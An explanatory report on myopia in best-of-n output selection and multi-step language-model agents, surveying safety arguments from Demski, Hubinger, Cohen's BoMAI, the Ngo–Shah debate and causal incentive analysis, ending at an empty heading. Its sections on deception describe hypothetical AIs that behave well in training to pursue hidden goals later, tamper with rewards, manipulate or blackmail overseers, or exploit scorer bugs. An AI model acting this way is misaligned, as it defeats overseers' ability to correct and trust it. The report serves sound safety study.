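# Myopia in output selection and in multi-step language-model agents

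## What are output selection, agent loops and myopia?

Output selection is a way to get better results from a language model (a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) without changing the model. The system generates several complete outputs for one request, a scorer rates them, and the user receives only the top-rated one. In an agent loop, the model takes an action, observes the result, and uses that result to choose its next action. A system is myopic if it gives no weight to consequences beyond some near limit, such as the current action or the current task.

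Safety researchers care about myopia mainly because a system with nothing to gain from later events should have less reason to deceive people or gather influence now. The claims that output selection is myopic by construction and that agent loops are not both need qualifying, and the qualifications depend on some definitions.

### Best-of-n

The simplest form of output selection is best-of-n. It runs as follows.

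1. The system gives the same prompt to the generator n times. Generation involves chance, so the n responses differ.
2. A scorer assigns each response a number.
3. The system releases the response with the highest number.
4. It throws the other n − 1 away.

In the notation of *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), best-of-N draws y₁, …, y_N independently from the model's distribution over responses to a prompt x, computes rᵢ = r(x, yᵢ) for each, and returns the response with the largest rᵢ. The function r can be a learned reward model, which is a second network that predicts what people would prefer, or a correctness check for mathematics and code. Because the draws are independent, the generator doesn't use earlier drafts when it writes a new one, so the fifth draft is not a revision of the fourth.

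Extra drafts help less and less. If no two responses tie, the scorer ranks the best of n drafts above, on average, a share n/(n + 1) of everything the model might have written for that prompt. That is 50% for one draft, 80% for four, 94% for sixteen and 98% for sixty-four. The gain can still be worth the extra compute. In OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answered questions using a web browser, evaluators preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time.

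The WebGPT team also called best-of-n "rejection sampling". Lambert (2025), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reserves that name for a closely related method in which developers then train the model on the winning responses. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes its reward model as a reranker rather than a training objective.

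### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls before the model returns a final message.

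In an agent loop like Codex's, earlier actions affect later ones through the prompt and through whatever the tools act on. Each new prompt includes the earlier calls and their outputs, or a condensed version once the history grows too long. Codex also edits files on the user's machine, and Bolin points out that this code, more than the closing message, is often the main output. If the agent deletes a file at the third call, the file is still missing at the thirtieth unless something has restored it.

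Suppose five colleagues need to find an hour next week when they can all meet. A best-of-n system gets their calendars in its prompt and drafts eight invitations, each with a proposed time. A scorer rates the drafts, and the system sends the highest-rated one and discards the other seven, which no colleague sees.

In an agent loop, the model might check the calendars, see that only one colleague's appointment rules out Thursday afternoon, write to ask whether it could move, provisionally book a room, read the reply and then send the invitation. By then the agent has changed several things. The colleague has read a message, other people can no longer book the room, and the model's prompt contains a reply to its own message. If that message was curt and the colleague refused, the agent has to continue from the refusal.

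### Selection and control

Before language-model agents were common, Demski (2019) drew the underlying contrast in *Selection vs Control*, complaining that people use "optimization" for two different things.

A selection process can try any option, get feedback on how good it is, and then try another. Trying one option does not change the value of the rest, and only the final output counts. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, which proposes candidate solutions to a problem, evaluates each, and eventually outputs one. A control process can take only one path. An example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to steer through a single flight. It gets no feedback on flights it did not make, and every turn affects both the result and which turns remain possible. *Control vs Selection*, a later post that builds on Demski's, describes a selection counterpart to the missile,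 a device that teleports its user to any point in space and back so that the user can look around before choosing a target.

Best-of-n is a weak form of selection. Demski treats a filter, which accepts some options and rejects others, as the most basic case of selection, limited because it allows only one iteration. The agent that wrote to a colleague about Thursday is a controller.

A process can have one mark of selection but lack another, as one of Demski's borderline cases shows. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with fixed odds. Pulling one lever doesn't change the odds on the others, which resembles selection, but Demski counts the problem as control because the gambler loses real money on each bad pull. Selection therefore requires more than independence between the options. Best-of-n qualifies partly because a rejected draft has no consequence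 beyond the computing time it used. An agent that tried eight repairs in turn on a company's live database, and then kept the best, would not be selecting in this sense.

Real systems mix selection and control. A chess program has to play each move well in a game it cannot take back, which is control, but it chooses the move by evaluating many candidates, which is selection. Demski describes search inside the controller as the best known way to build very powerful controllers. Simple controllers such as thermostats work without search. The inner search relies on a model of the situation and is only as good as that model, while the move's actual quality depends on what happens in the real game. A controller can also be the product of a search process, as when engineers use search to train a robot's controller in simulation.

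Language-model systems do both selection and control. A model inside a loop can weigh several commands in its reasoning before it issues one. Selection can also happen over whole agent sessions. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026) describes an option that makes Codex run two to four independent attempts at a task, each a full session, so that the best result can be chosen. WebGPT already had this structure in 2021, since the model browsed the web before it wrote each answer. Whether systems like these count as selection or control depends on which layer is being described. Demski doesn't formally define the two terms, and ends by suggesting that they may be better for classifying kinds of analysis than kinds of object. That looser reading is enough for this report.

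### Steps, episodes and returns

The more exact terms come from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a learner tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded actions.

A step is one action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, defines a step as ending wherever a reward arrives or the environment gives a response that the next action could depend on. A step can be any length. A model that writes a 3,000-word report takes one step if nothing outside the model responds before the end, even though it produces the words one after another. A one-line command that brings back an error message is also a step.

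An episode is the unit of activity that designers treat as separate and score as a whole, such as one answer, one game or one coding task. It may contain one step or thousands, and its length need not be fixed in advance. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on what both sides say. When an episode ends, the designers reset the situation before the next one starts. However, Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, warns that the span over which training actually rewards planning, the "incentivized episode", may differ from the unit the designers intended.

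The return is what ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize. It is the current reward plus all the later rewards in the episode, usually with a discount:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts now. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. This gives the learner a mild reason to reach the reward sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

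A small γ can make an agent choose a smaller immediate reward over a larger later one. Suppose the scheduling agent can either send an invitation at once, for a reward of 2 now, or ask around first, for a reward of 5 at the next step. The returns are 2 and 5γ, so asking around is better when γ = 0.9 (4.5 against 2), and sending the invitation at once is better when γ is below 0.4. At γ = 0, the later reward adds nothing to the return.

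Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, use this framework to separate two ways of training language models. In the older one, an episode consists of one prompt and one response, and training maximizes the expected value of the response's single score. Discounting has no effect because there is no later reward. In the newer one, the model acts over many steps, its actions help determine the situation it meets next, and training maximizes the expected discounted sum of scores. Only the newer setting has cross-step incentives, meaning that an action can be reinforced for its effect on scores at later steps of the same episode.

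### Myopia per step and per episode

Training with a discount factor of zero (γ = 0) is myopic at each step. Farquhar and colleagues write the rule as choosing the action with the highest immediate reward in each situation, ignoring the expected value of everything that follows. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger call such an agent "time-limited myopic" and say it has a time discount rate of zero. That phrase can mislead, because in economics a discount rate of zero means that the future counts in full.

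Myopia per episode is a weaker condition than myopia per step, because the agent considers everything up to the end of the episode but nothing after it. The agent that asks around before it sends an invitation is not myopic per step, but it may still be entirely myopic per episode if next month's meeting doesn't affect what it does today. Xu and Hubinger isolate myopia per episode with a toy case in which pressing a button gives a reward of +1 in the current episode and -10 in the next. An agent that maximizes reward and is myopic per episode should press the button every time.

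Per-step and per-episode myopia are the same when a model gives a single answer to a single prompt, since the episode has only one step. They differ greatly in a coding session with two hundred tool calls, so "myopic" is ambiguous there unless one adds "per step" or "per episode".

### Myopic training and myopic cognition

So far "myopic" has mostly described what training rewards, but it can also describe the resulting model. Training is myopic if it reinforces each action only by that action's immediate reward. A model's cognition is myopic if the model gives no weight to consequences beyond the current step or episode. Xu and Hubinger stress that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it. They add that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

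Thinking about the future is easy to confuse with valuing it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) separates the two with a chess example. A model that has to predict a strong player's next move does better if it works out how the opponent will reply several moves on. Such a model may reason at length about later events but give their outcomes no weight, in which case its cognition would be myopic in the sense used here.

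Farquhar and colleagues note that agents trained myopically can still learn policies that work over longer horizons, just as models trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) write coherent paragraphs. Coherence over many steps is therefore poor evidence about whether the training or the finished model is myopic. An engineer can read the discount factor off the training code, but it is much harder to establish what a finished model gives weight to. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* lists a method for verifying this among the things that would count as a major success.

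Best-of-n fits awkwardly into this scheme because it involves no training. The generator's cognition comes from its earlier training, and the selection happens afterwards, outside the model. The question of whether the system is myopic therefore splits into at least four questions, and almost any combination of answers is possible for a given system.

1. How far ahead do the scores look? A scorer could rate the eight invitations on their wording alone. It could also forecast whether all five people will turn up, or whether they will still be glad of the meeting a month later.
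2. What does the generator aim at? The scorer can choose only among the drafts it receives. If the model that writes them has aims that reach past this one meeting, all eight drafts may serve those aims.
3. Do actions change later inputs? The seven rejected invitations leave no trace. The message to the colleague does, and so does the hold on the room.
4. Do results feed into later selection? The office might record which invitations people accepted, and use the record to retrain the model or to choose between two models. What the system writes this week then affects which system writes next week's invitations, even if each week's choice looked self-contained.

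## What safety is myopia supposed to bring?

Researchers have claimed at least four safety benefits for myopia. The claims concern different kinds of system, from ordinary supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) to a hypothetical superhuman agent, so support for one does not necessarily apply to the others.

1. A myopic system has no reason to accept a lower score now for the sake of a higher score later. Demski makes this argument for supervised learning in *Partial Agency*.
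2. It therefore has no reason to behave well during training so that it can act differently afterwards. For Hubinger, this is the main reason to want myopia.
3. It has no reason to gather resources or to tamper with future evaluations, because neither would pay off soon enough to matter to it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a theoretical agent around this idea.
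4. If an overseer rates each action by how useful it looks, small errors in those ratings are less likely to reward a catastrophe than small errors in a reward for long-run results. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued this in 2020.

Benefits 1 to 3 concern what a system stands to gain, while benefit 4 concerns mistakes by whoever supplies the feedback and could hold even if the finished model plans far ahead.

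### Deception as a trade between present and future

Suppose a neural network answers a series of questions and could make the second question easier by answering the first one slightly worse. Supervised learning adjusts the network for each question separately. The worse first answer weakens whatever parts of the network produced it, while the good second answer strengthens the parts that took advantage of the easy question, even if they did nothing to make it easy. Demski compares these parts to parasites. The full loss on the first question weakens the habit of manipulating questions, but only a share of the gain on the second strengthens it, so the habit tends to die out. Multi-step reinforcement learning lacks this protection because it is designed to credit earlier actions with later rewards.

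Demski acknowledges a gap in the argument. If the same part of the network both makes the question easier and exploits the result, it gets the full gain. This could happen if the network contains an inner optimizer, a learned component that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. An inner optimizer could also give myopic answers throughout training while holding longer-term values.

Benefit 2 concerns deceptively aligned models. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues describe "deceptive alignment", in which a model has a goal of its own but scores well on the training objective to avoid being modified by training. Such a model is likely to stop cooperating as soon as it believes that training will no longer change it. Until then, it gives up some of what it wants now to get more later, which a model that gives no weight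 to the future has no reason to do.

A 2023 survey, *non myopia stories*, illustrates this with an AI that collects stamps. Training scores it at the end of each day on all the stamps it has collected, but the AI cares only about blue ones. If it cares only about today, it passes up other colours and gets a low score, so training pushes against its preference. If it cares about all future days, it may collect every colour during training, keep its preference, and pursue blue stamps once nobody can correct it. Myopia would make the wrong goal visible in the score here, though it would not remove the goal.

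The survey also reports Hubinger's point that training only on today's score could push a myopic model towards far-sightedness, because the far-sighted collector picks up every colour and so scores better today than the myopic one. Training could instead correct the goal, which would be harmless, but extending the model's horizon might be a smaller change than writing a complicated goal into it. A goal with no end date may also be simpler to represent, because "maximize stamps indefinitely" needs no clause about 11:59 pm. These are conjectures about which changes training can make most easily, and Hubinger's applies only to a model that already has a goal of its own and understands how training works. If they are right, myopic training could undermine the myopic cognition that benefit 2 depends on.

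Even a model that stayed myopic would not be safe in every respect. *Fitness-Seekers*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes "schemers", which want something that influence after deployment would bring them, from "fitness-seekers", which want that influence itself or something close to it in the causal chain, such as a high score. Benefit 2 mainly protects against schemers. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, warns that fitness-seekers often take little to satisfy, so an outsider could win their help against the developers. Someone could make the same kind of deal with the stamp collector, offering it stamps today if it makes sure that a payment goes out tomorrow. The collector would then have a reason to work on tomorrow's payment even though it cares only about today.

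### A myopic agent in a sealed room

The case for benefit 3 begins with a worry about ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that could take over the world and give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life would maximize its reward by doing so, and people who might interfere would be obstacles. Limiting the agent to a single episode removes what it would gain from a lifetime of control, but it can still gain from outside events that affect its reward before the episode ends. For example, an agent with an internet connection might pay someone to interfere with its reward that same afternoon.

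Cohen and colleagues therefore place their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator reads the agent's text on a screen and types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps receive a reward of 0. BoMAI maximizes the plain sum of the rewards in the current episode, so it plans across steps within an episode and is myopic only in that it ignores later episodes.

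The box ensures that BoMAI can affect the outside world only after it has received the last reward that counts toward its objective. Gaining power in the outside world cannot increase that reward, so BoMAI has no incentive to seek it. An agent with a web browser can affect the outside world during its episode, so a short episode alone would not remove this incentive.

BoMAI also has to learn from experience that outside power is useless. It might hypothesize that its reward is the number the operator types, or that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the past equally well. But an agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that would eventually overwrite the stored reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent may misbehave even when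 a correct diagram of cause and effect shows no incentive to.

Their remedy is to penalise hypotheses for the memory they use during an episode. Each extra cell of memory multiplies a hypothesis's starting weight in BoMAI's beliefs by β, a number between 0 and 1. This favours hypotheses in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens, because tracking how it changes during the episode takes extra memory. Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis "benign" if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign hypotheses approaches 1.

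The proof runs as follows.

1. BoMAI's preferred hypothesis eventually becomes accurate about the results of BoMAI's own behaviour.
2. If β is small enough, that hypothesis very probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate description of the world would.
3. By assumption, any hypothesis that is accurate but not benign uses more memory than this.
4. The preferred hypothesis must therefore be benign.

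The assumption in step 3 is called the Space Requirements Assumption. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence of it in ten simulated control tasks. They found that successful agents tended to use wider neural networks on tasks with more variables, from 24 units for balancing a pole (four variables) to 1,600 for the hardest walking task (24 variables). They call this evidence preliminary, and it is only loosely related to the assumption. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

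Another assumption, Prior Support, makes BoMAI impossible to build. It requires the true environment to be among the hypotheses that BoMAI considers, so BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The true policy of a human mentor, who takes over some episodes to help BoMAI explore, must also be among the policies it considers. The proof also assumes that the room does not leak and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Even then, the guarantee covers only what happens eventually, and Cohen and colleagues offer informal arguments for the period before that.

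BoMAI also has no incentive to be correct beyond what the operator can recognize, because its reward depends on convincing the operator. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last proposal. That seems reasonable if people check the proposals before acting on them. A faulty design that the operator takes out of the room can do damage even if BoMAI was not optimizing for harm.

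"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" takes blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to harm the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would not care whether the threat was carried out. The paper answers that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room, so the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing.

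### The button game

In Xu and Hubinger's button game, an agent that presses the button gets +1 now, and the agent in the next episode gets −10. The game is a small test of benefit 2. Refraining stands in for deception, because both give up reward now for more later. If every agent in a long series presses, each one after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9, whereas each gets 0 if they all refrain. An agent that is myopic per episode should still press, since the −10 falls on its successor, but *Open Problems with Myopia* describes several ways it might not.

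The agent might reason about similar agents at other times. The previous agent probably thinks much as this one does, so this agent's choice is evidence about whether the previous one pressed. Let p be the probability that the previous agent pressed if this one presses, and q the probability that it pressed if this one refrains. Pressing then has an expected value of 1 − 10p and refraining −10q, so refraining is better whenever p − q is greater than 0.1. If the two agents always choose alike, refraining is better by 9.

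Whether an agent should reason in this way depends on its decision theory. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice count, and since the previous agent has already acted, pressing is always worth 1 more than refraining. Under some rival theories, the choices of similar agents are linked, so the agent should refrain. *Non myopia stories* adds that myopic training works against this kind of cooperation because cooperating lowers the score in the current episode. This protection ends when training does, and it fails if the cooperation itself raises the current score, as it could for a deceptive model.

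An agent might also be unsure which time step it is in. Suppose pressing gives +1 now and −10 to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that puts probability p on already being past step 1,000 should value pressing at 1 − 10p, so it should refrain if p is above 10%. This needs no unusual decision theory. Similarly, a model that cannot tell training from deployment might behave deceptively because it might already be in the situation where deception would benefit it.

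Xu and Hubinger suggest that BoMAI's design might help with both problems, because BoMAI plans using only the most probable hypothesis. In the second version of the game, such an agent would press, ignoring a 20% chance that it is past step 1,000. But a commenter pointed out that this doesn't help if the troublesome hypothesis is the most probable one.

In a stranger case, an agent can press one of two buttons. "DEFERENCE" gives the current agent -1 and the previous agent 10, while "STOP" gives the current agent 1 and ends the environment. An agent that takes its own existence as given should press "STOP". But if it suspected that its predecessor might be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, it would have a reason to press "DEFERENCE".

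Finally, the myopic goal may itself be unsafe. An agent whose only goal at each moment is "do not press the button" is fully myopic and never presses it. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic is not enough to show that it is safe. Xu and Hubinger think the most worrying example, a model with the myopic goal of doing well in training, is unlikely in practice. That goal seems more complicated than most training objectives, and they see no series of small improvements by which training would reach it.

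One possible remedy is to build agents that never cooperate with other versions of themselves and never doubt where they are. Causal decision theory gives some of this behaviour, but an agent that follows it would often have a reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent, because it could do better that way. According to *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, nobody knows how to estimate the right time limit for an AI, which may be too incapable to be useful if the limit is too short and may be deceptive if it is too long.

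Even an agent that presses every time could have reason to interfere with its current reward. In Xu and Hubinger's example, an agent that maximizes its overseer's approval has an incentive to alter the overseer's brain chemistry. Benefit 3 covers only evaluations that come too late to count toward what the agent maximizes.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes agents harder to train and has no clear safety benefit. It is harder because an overseer has to judge each action before seeing its results. If an agent sends an email, ordinary reinforcement learning can wait until the reply arrives to give a high or low reward, which the learning algorithm then attributes to the email. In myopic training, the overseer has to decide immediately whether the email was a good idea. Ngo thinks AlphaGo, which learned to play Go at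 a superhuman level, would have taken years or decades longer to develop if its developers had needed to understand the value of each move before they could train it.

Ngo's first argument about safety is that far-sighted feedback can restore the foresight that myopia is meant to remove. In the scheduling agent's case, with a discount factor of 0.9, an overseer who forecasts perfectly would give an approval of 2 for sending the invitation at once and 4.5 for asking around first. A myopic agent that picks the action with higher approval would therefore ask around first, just as a far-sighted agent would. If the agent has to work out which action will get more approval, it benefits from planning ahead.

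The equivalence is general. Let M(s, a) be the approval for taking action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Now define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The best long-run value of an action is its reward plus γ times the best value available afterwards. If M gives the values, the two γ terms cancel and leave M(s, a). A far-sighted agent that maximizes R therefore ranks actions exactly as a myopic agent that maximizes M does. Ngo notes that this holds only if the agent cannot influence the training process.

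Tampering breaks that condition. Ngo accepts that a far-sighted agent could learn to steer towards moments when it could inflate its reward, while a myopic agent would not do so systematically, but doubts that this difference matters much in practice. An agent is unlikely to discover how to rewrite its own training code by random trial, so one that manages it probably intended to. Developers therefore need to prevent that intention from forming.

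Ngo also doubts that myopic training would stop an agent from manipulating its overseer. If an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book to judge the first paragraph. If the planned book contains persuasive pro-AI propaganda, a detailed prediction exposes the overseer to it, which may lead the overseer to rate the first paragraph more highly. A vaguer prediction might protect the overseer, but it would be too vague for supervising skilled work, such as making the right bolts months before a rocket needs them.

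Shah agreed that perfect approval could be turned into perfect reward, and that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. But real feedback contains errors, and most simple long-run rewards make resources and power useful, so a small mistake in specifying one can reward a catastrophe. When an overseer rates actions one by one, a catastrophe would usually be rewarded only if the overseer approved of the dangerous action itself. Shah's example was a boat-racing agent that learned to go round in circles because its automated reward favoured it, though a person watching would not have approved.

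Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the overseer approves of whatever seems likely to produce more berries, the agent will learn to gather power to get more berries, much as it would under a long-run reward. Shah answered that the overseer would object if they saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo thought that an overseer who could notice this could also penalize it through an ordinary reward.

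Shah also suggested that the overseer could wait for a series of actions to finish and then rate each one, which would reduce the drawback of judging actions in advance. Ngo pointed out that this would bring back the incentive for multi-step manipulation. If ten actions together trick the overseer into admiring the result, all ten get higher ratings.

By the end, Ngo and Shah largely agreed on the source of their disagreement. Ngo expected that competitive training would require the overseer to rate actions by predicting and evaluating their consequences. Shah thought overseers could also judge actions in other ways, especially if they were more capable than the agent. Methods such as debate, in which AI systems criticize each other's answers, are meant to make overseers more capable in this sense. Shah conceded that myopic training would probably be little better than ordinary reinforcement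 learning if the agent were more capable than its overseer.

Ngo's equivalence shows that a discount factor of zero does not make a system safe when the approvals already contain long-run forecasts. Shah's argument gives a reason to expect fewer disasters when approvals are imperfect, provided the overseer can recognize a bad action. MONA, a later training method, relied on this kind of approval. In the same discussion, Demski suggested that a useful definition of myopic training should require that small errors in the feedback are unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome. Myopic training alone would not ensure that a system that copies a far-sighted learner meets that standard.

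### Can a powerful objective be myopic?

In 2021 Hubinger proposed a plan for building safe AI. The first step was to find a simple and natural class of agents that could do everything people want from advanced AI but would never act deceptively. Hubinger suggested a kind of myopic agent whose goal concerns only its own output. One example is an agent that tries to give the answer that HCH would give, where HCH is a hypothetical arrangement in which a person answers a question with help from many copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies.

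Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, thought that this first step was the whole difficulty. Designing a complex nanotechnological system, for example, means choosing details now for their effects over hours and days. Something has to do that far-sighted work, even if the individual components look myopic. He endorsed another participant's summary, which compared this to a conservation law: if an AI's plans reliably bring about particular distant consequences, the AI must have reasoned about distant consequences.

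Hubinger agreed that a competitive myopic agent would need to understand long-term planning, but disagreed about what the agent would use that understanding for. An agent that imitates HCH might reason at length about how a plan would turn out, but only to work out what HCH would say. It would not choose its answer to make the plan succeed. Hubinger called such an agent myopic in the only sense that matters, which is that it has no reason to deceive anyone.

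A participant who was trying to represent Yudkowsky's position argued that an imitation good enough to capture far-sighted planning should also capture any tendency to deceive, while one too poor to capture the deception has probably lost the useful planning as well. Hubinger's answer was to imitate something that would not deceive. People could not run HCH instead, because it would be far too inefficient.

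Yudkowsky objected that the copies would be imperfect, and that their errors would become lethal once the system did a vast amount of work. He argued that copies good enough to avoid this would arrive years after someone had built dangerous AI by an easier route. Hubinger accepted this as a fair objection to plain imitation, and conceded that HCH was probably not capable enough anyway. But he thought a myopic agent could safely pursue more powerful objectives.

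Yudkowsky is right that a system cannot reliably produce good long-term plans unless something in it, or in what it copies, does long-term reasoning. But this does not show that the system must want the outcomes it reasons about. Hubinger's reply holds for an agent whose goal is only to match an output, but it does not explain how to obtain such an agent. Ngo asked why a system trained to imitate HCH would not pick up HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do the long-term planning either way. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a model with a goal other than imitation. The plan therefore included a method for checking whether a model was myopic, and Hubinger guessed that developing this method would be the hardest step.

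## Does choosing among complete outputs make the selector myopic?

Hubinger guessed that checking whether a trained model is myopic would be the hardest step. In a best-of-n system, the selection itself is much easier to check, because a few lines of ordinary code find the largest of n numbers. This suggests a four-premise argument that output selection is myopic by construction.

1. The drafts affect nothing outside the system before release.
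2. The scorer settles every score before release, and nobody changes it afterwards.
3. No score depends on what a draft really causes.
4. Nothing carries over from one selection to the next.

If all four premises hold, later events cannot change the number the selector maximizes, so the selector gains nothing from them. The argument is valid, but many systems break at least one premise, and even a system that meets all four can choose an output because of the effects that output is expected to have months later.

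### Control incentives

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows between nodes show what affects what. Some nodes are decisions, some are utilities (the numbers the decision-maker tries to maximize), and the rest are other facts about the situation. An arrow into a decision comes from something the decision-maker knows when choosing.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which parts of the world an agent has reason to influence. One example is a system that recommends posts to maximize clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. If it is easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, the system can get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions. It then has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short, on the user's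 opinions.

To test for a control incentive on some variable X, start from the agent's best decision. Swap in an alternative decision d, but only as far as its effect on X is concerned, and leave everything else as it was. Let U be the original utility and U_{X_d} the utility after the swap. The agent has a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U].

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility. The absence of such a chain therefore rules out the incentive for any probabilities and utilities, but the presence of one doesn't show how strong the incentive would be.

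In best-of-n, the prompt affects the drafts, the drafts affect the scores, and the scores inform the choice. The utility is the score of the released draft, so it depends on the scores and the choice. The choice also affects later events, such as what the user does with the answer. If the four premises hold, those events do not affect the utility, so the selector cannot have a control incentive over them.

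The selector would still do better, by its own measure, if it could make the scorer give every output the top score. Everitt and colleagues say a variable has "value of control" if setting it would help the agent, whether or not the agent can influence it. The scorer therefore has value of control for the selector. But the selector chooses after the scoring, and its choice does not affect the scorer, so the selector has no control incentive.

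A selector can also have a large, predictable effect on something it has no incentive to control. If a scorer gives higher scores to confident wording, the system will release confidently worded answers, and some users will come to trust it too much. Their excess trust is a side effect because it does not raise any score, but it is just as harmful as it would be if it did.

### Where the premises fail

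Premise 1 seems most likely to hold when the drafts are plain text and the scorer is a program. It is never strictly true with a human scorer. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that a person must receive information about an action to approve it, and that any information they receive changes their mental state. For example, someone who reads eight invitations in a row may rate the fourth differently because of the third.

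Programs can break the premise too. A test suite runs the code that it scores, so a draft that deletes files will delete them during scoring unless the developers have isolated the test machine. In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai described a more exotic case in which a model's output triggers a flaw in the code that processes it, takes over the computer and overwrites the stored loss. Another commenter said they would be very surprised to see this, because a goal about a particular memory location requires a complicated model of the computer. That is a reasonable answer about which goals training produces, but if one of sixty-four drafts happens to make the scorer return an enormous number, the system will release that draft even if the model has no such goal.

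In these cases the draft affects the world, and through it the score, before the selector chooses. So the selector still has no control incentive, but whatever writes the drafts may have one.

Premises 2 and 3 overlap, since a score that is final before release cannot depend on what the release causes. However, only one of them holds if a company tries each draft on a few hundred users, scores the drafts by how those users behave, and then releases the highest-scoring draft to everyone. The scores are final before the general release, but they depend on the real consequences of showing people the drafts. Both premises fail if a reviewer can revise a rating after seeing how people reacted to the released draft.

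Premise 4 nearly always fails to some degree, because the answer a user receives influences what they ask next. This alone does not create a control incentive, because the selector maximizes only the present score, even though its choice also affects the next prompt and the next score. This carry-over matters when some other process, such as retraining, responds to the scores of many selections.

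### Two scorers and one pool of drafts

Suppose an online language course uses a model to write two study plans for new learners. The company can rate each plan on its immediate quality as a piece of writing and on its forecast retention, the share of learners expected to still be using the course in six months. In this illustration, Plan A has an immediate quality of 0.8 and a forecast retention of 0.3, while Plan B has a quality of 0.6 and a retention of 0.7.

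A scorer that evaluates only the text picks A, and a scorer that forecasts retention picks B. The model, the drafts and the code that finds the larger number are the same in both cases. If the company uses a weighted average of the two scores, with weight w on retention, A gets 0.8 − 0.5w and B gets 0.6 + 0.1w, so B wins when w is above one third.

With the retention forecaster, the system chooses B for its predicted effect on retention six months later, even though it makes one choice and all four premises can hold. The forecast is made before release, so what learners actually do in six months doesn't affect the score. If the forecaster is accurate, the company gets much the same result as it would from a selector that could see the future.

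This is the counterpart of Ngo's point that far-sighted feedback can restore foresight to a myopically trained agent. *non myopia stories* describes an AI that adds one feature to a company's code per episode, and a programmer who rates each feature by guessing how many new users it will attract. Training has to build that foresight into the model gradually, whereas in output selection the company gets it immediately by installing a different scorer.

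The selector can still account for long-run effects only through its forecaster's predictions, and predicted retention can differ from actual retention. If Plan B would keep learners in some way that the forecaster cannot foresee, it gets no credit for this. If the forecaster wrongly gives Plan A 0.9, the system releases A, and nothing that happens over the next six months can reverse that choice.

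Scoring outputs with a forecast can also reward changing people. In the recommender example, Everitt and colleagues suggest replacing real clicks with clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Altering the user's opinions then no longer raises the score. But they warn that the model must predict what the original user would click on, without including the effect of earlier posts on that user's opinions. One way to do this is to train it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post alone.

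A retention forecaster can hardly meet this condition, because it predicts how learners will behave after six months of using the course. If Plan B would retain learners by making them anxious about missing a day, an accurate forecaster will score it higher because of that anxiety. The score depends on the learners' predicted feelings rather than their actual ones, and the system releases the plan that produces those feelings.

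### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

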